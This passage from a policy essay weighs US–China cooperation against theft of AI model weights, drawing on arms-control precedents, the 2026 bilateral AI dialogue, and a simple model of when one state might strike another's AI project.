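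The ban that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose on publishing models with expert virology skills is easier to check than any of these measures, because anyone can see when a model appears online. The two countries would need to agree on a test that models must pass before publication. The test questions could be dangerous, so each government might run the test at home and report only whether a model passed. Even that would reveal something about what unreleased models can do. If a model failed, its developer might remove its knowledge of virology and then publish it, though someone else could restore that knowledge through further training.

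Such a ban would probably restrict Chinese companies more than American ones, because Chinese companies publish more of their best models. China might therefore want something in return, such as easier access to chips.

### What earlier agreements achieved

In 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, the United States began paying to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons through the Nunn–Lugar programme, named after the senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The programme helped to deactivate more than 7,600 nuclear warheads, and by 1996 Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had no nuclear weapons left on their territory. In 1994 American teams also flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a poorly protected site in Kazakhstan to Tennessee.

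Russia accepted this help when it was short of money, and even then it kept Americans out of many buildings. As it grew richer and relations worsened, it wanted less help. The original agreement ended in 2013, and Russia stopped most of the remaining work on nuclear security at the end of 2014. A rich country with a leading AI laboratory needs foreign money even less. It might want the other side's security knowledge, but governments are more reluctant to share that than to pay for fences.

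United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 shows how major powers can impose a duty on every other state. The council adopted it unanimously, a few months after the exposure of Khan's network. It requires states to secure dangerous materials and to pass laws against attempts by terrorists and other non-state actors to acquire weapons of mass destruction. Nearly all UN members have since reported on their laws at least once. But the committee that receives the reports has no inspectors of its own and cannot punish a government that passes a law and then ignores it.

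A similar resolution on model weights could help police in countries without suitable laws against buying or selling stolen weights. It would do less to improve how laboratories guard their weights. China and the United States also disagree about the right forum. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in September that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

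The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing or keeping biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax from a military facility in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, did not admit until 1992 that the military was responsible.

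Governments negotiated for years over inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft rules in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would miss cheats but could expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence research. An AI company could make the same argument against inspections of its security. The objection is weaker against a ban on publishing dangerous models, because nobody has to enter a laboratory to see a violation.

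### American and Chinese talks in 2026

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no agreement. In May 2026 the two countries agreed at a summit in Beijing to begin a new round, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the first session took place in the United States in September, as part of trade negotiations.

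Later that month, Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the leaders met again, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would share methods for testing AI models and create a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

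Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. The agreement does not cover the theft of model weights, and thieves would not consider themselves bound by it.

It is unclear whether the separate dialogue met in November as planned. According to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, the two governments had confirmed a session for the 27th, but no public account of it seems to have appeared by early December.

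Stolen weights do not seem to appear in any public description of these talks. A theft might count as an "AI incident", but neither government appears to have publicly defined the term. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked whether it includes a stolen model and who would answer at each end, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

Wu's second question matters because Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, chaired the first session. Both mainly deal with economic policy, but intelligence services or the police would be more likely to hear about a theft. The armed forces have their own contacts. Defence officials discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, but progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents has been slow, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon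 official says* (2026).

A channel is also of little use if one side refuses to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry refused an American request for a call between defence ministers. An agreement to answer calls about thefts even during other disputes would make the new channel more useful. It would also be more realistic than a large treaty, which Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

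Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could ask their officials to add stolen models to the list of incidents.

### When the partners are also thieves

The governments that would cooperate against theft are probably also the most likely to steal weights, because they have the best spies and the most to gain. In Shenzhen the leaders avoided discussing a spying scandal involving the chip company Nvidia, according to Bessent's account in AsiaOne. They would find it harder to avoid discussing spying in an agreement about stolen weights. A promise not to steal would be hard to check, and neither side would have much reason to believe the other's.

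They could instead agree on how any government should guard another country's weights if it had them, which would not require anyone to admit to a theft. In the earlier example, B and five thieving governments each had a 3 per cent chance per year of losing a copy to a gang, so the chance that at least one of them would lose a copy was 17 per cent per year. If each halved its own risk, that would fall to about 9 per cent. Even without an agreement, each government would have a selfish reason to reduce its risk, since it would not want terrorists to get the model either.

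Helping a rival with security is harder. Good advice would also shut out A's own spies, so B may suspect, with good reason, that A has left itself a way in. Documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggested that the US National Security Agency had put a secret weakness into a published standard for generating random numbers, and US standards officials withdrew the method the following year.

Advice about general principles is less risky, because the other side can study it and build its own version. In 1962 an American official publicly described the idea of locks to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar, but didn't reveal how to open the American ones. RAND's published list of security measures can help in the same way.

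Even a general discussion can reveal more than the participants intend. Former American officials told Chow that the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That insight may help persuade sceptics in Washington to support the talks, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say less. A warning about a particular thief requires less openness about a country's own AI than a long discussion of what its models can do.

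Open release limits what this cooperation can achieve. Suppose joint measures reduce the yearly chance that a gang steals B's model from 20 to 5 per cent, but someone publishes an equally capable model after six months. The measures lower the chance of theft during those six months from about 11 to 2.5 per cent, but after that the gang can download the published model. Cooperation against theft and a ban on publishing the most dangerous models would therefore each make the other more valuable.

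Some criminals work for governments. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese company, with hacking for Chinese ministries, and sometimes hacking on their own initiative to sell what they found. If a company like that stole B's weights, B might ask a ministry to arrest people it had hired, and the ministry might prefer to buy the stolen copy.

Governments sometimes act against gangs that mainly harm a rival. In January 2022, after a request from the United States, Russia's security service arrested members of REvil, a gang that had extorted money from American companies. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and the cooperation soon broke down. An agreement on stolen weights might last longer, because terrorists with a biological weapon would threaten both sides. But a serious crisis could interrupt it when each government most needed reliable information.

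### The effect on the strike incentive

In the earlier calculation, A had a reason to strike before a theft only if the three careless thieves had more than about a 30 per cent chance of getting copies. A would therefore hold back if joint measures kept the chance below that level, even if those measures did not stop every theft.

Cooperation could also give A more to lose by striking. Suppose B's warnings and intelligence are worth 5 points to A, and an attack would end them. A would then lose 15 points by striking instead of 10, and would hold back unless the careless thieves had more than about a 66 per cent chance of success. A would hold back even if better security also kept A's own spies out, because it would then gain 12 points from striking, less than the 15 it would lose. Cooperation this useful might therefore prevent an attack driven partly by fear of B's power, even without reducing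 that power.

An alert channel that nobody has used to report a theft is worth much less than 5 points. A would probably have to see that B's warnings were honest and useful before it gave up a chance to strike in order to keep receiving them. The first few warnings might therefore matter more than the wording of the agreement.

None of these measures would make B's own research safer. If B started an intelligence recursion with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, A could gain 20 points from a strike even if nobody stole the model, which is still more than 15. The incident channel might help if B also used it to report its own accidents. Researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, points out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese systems, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack.
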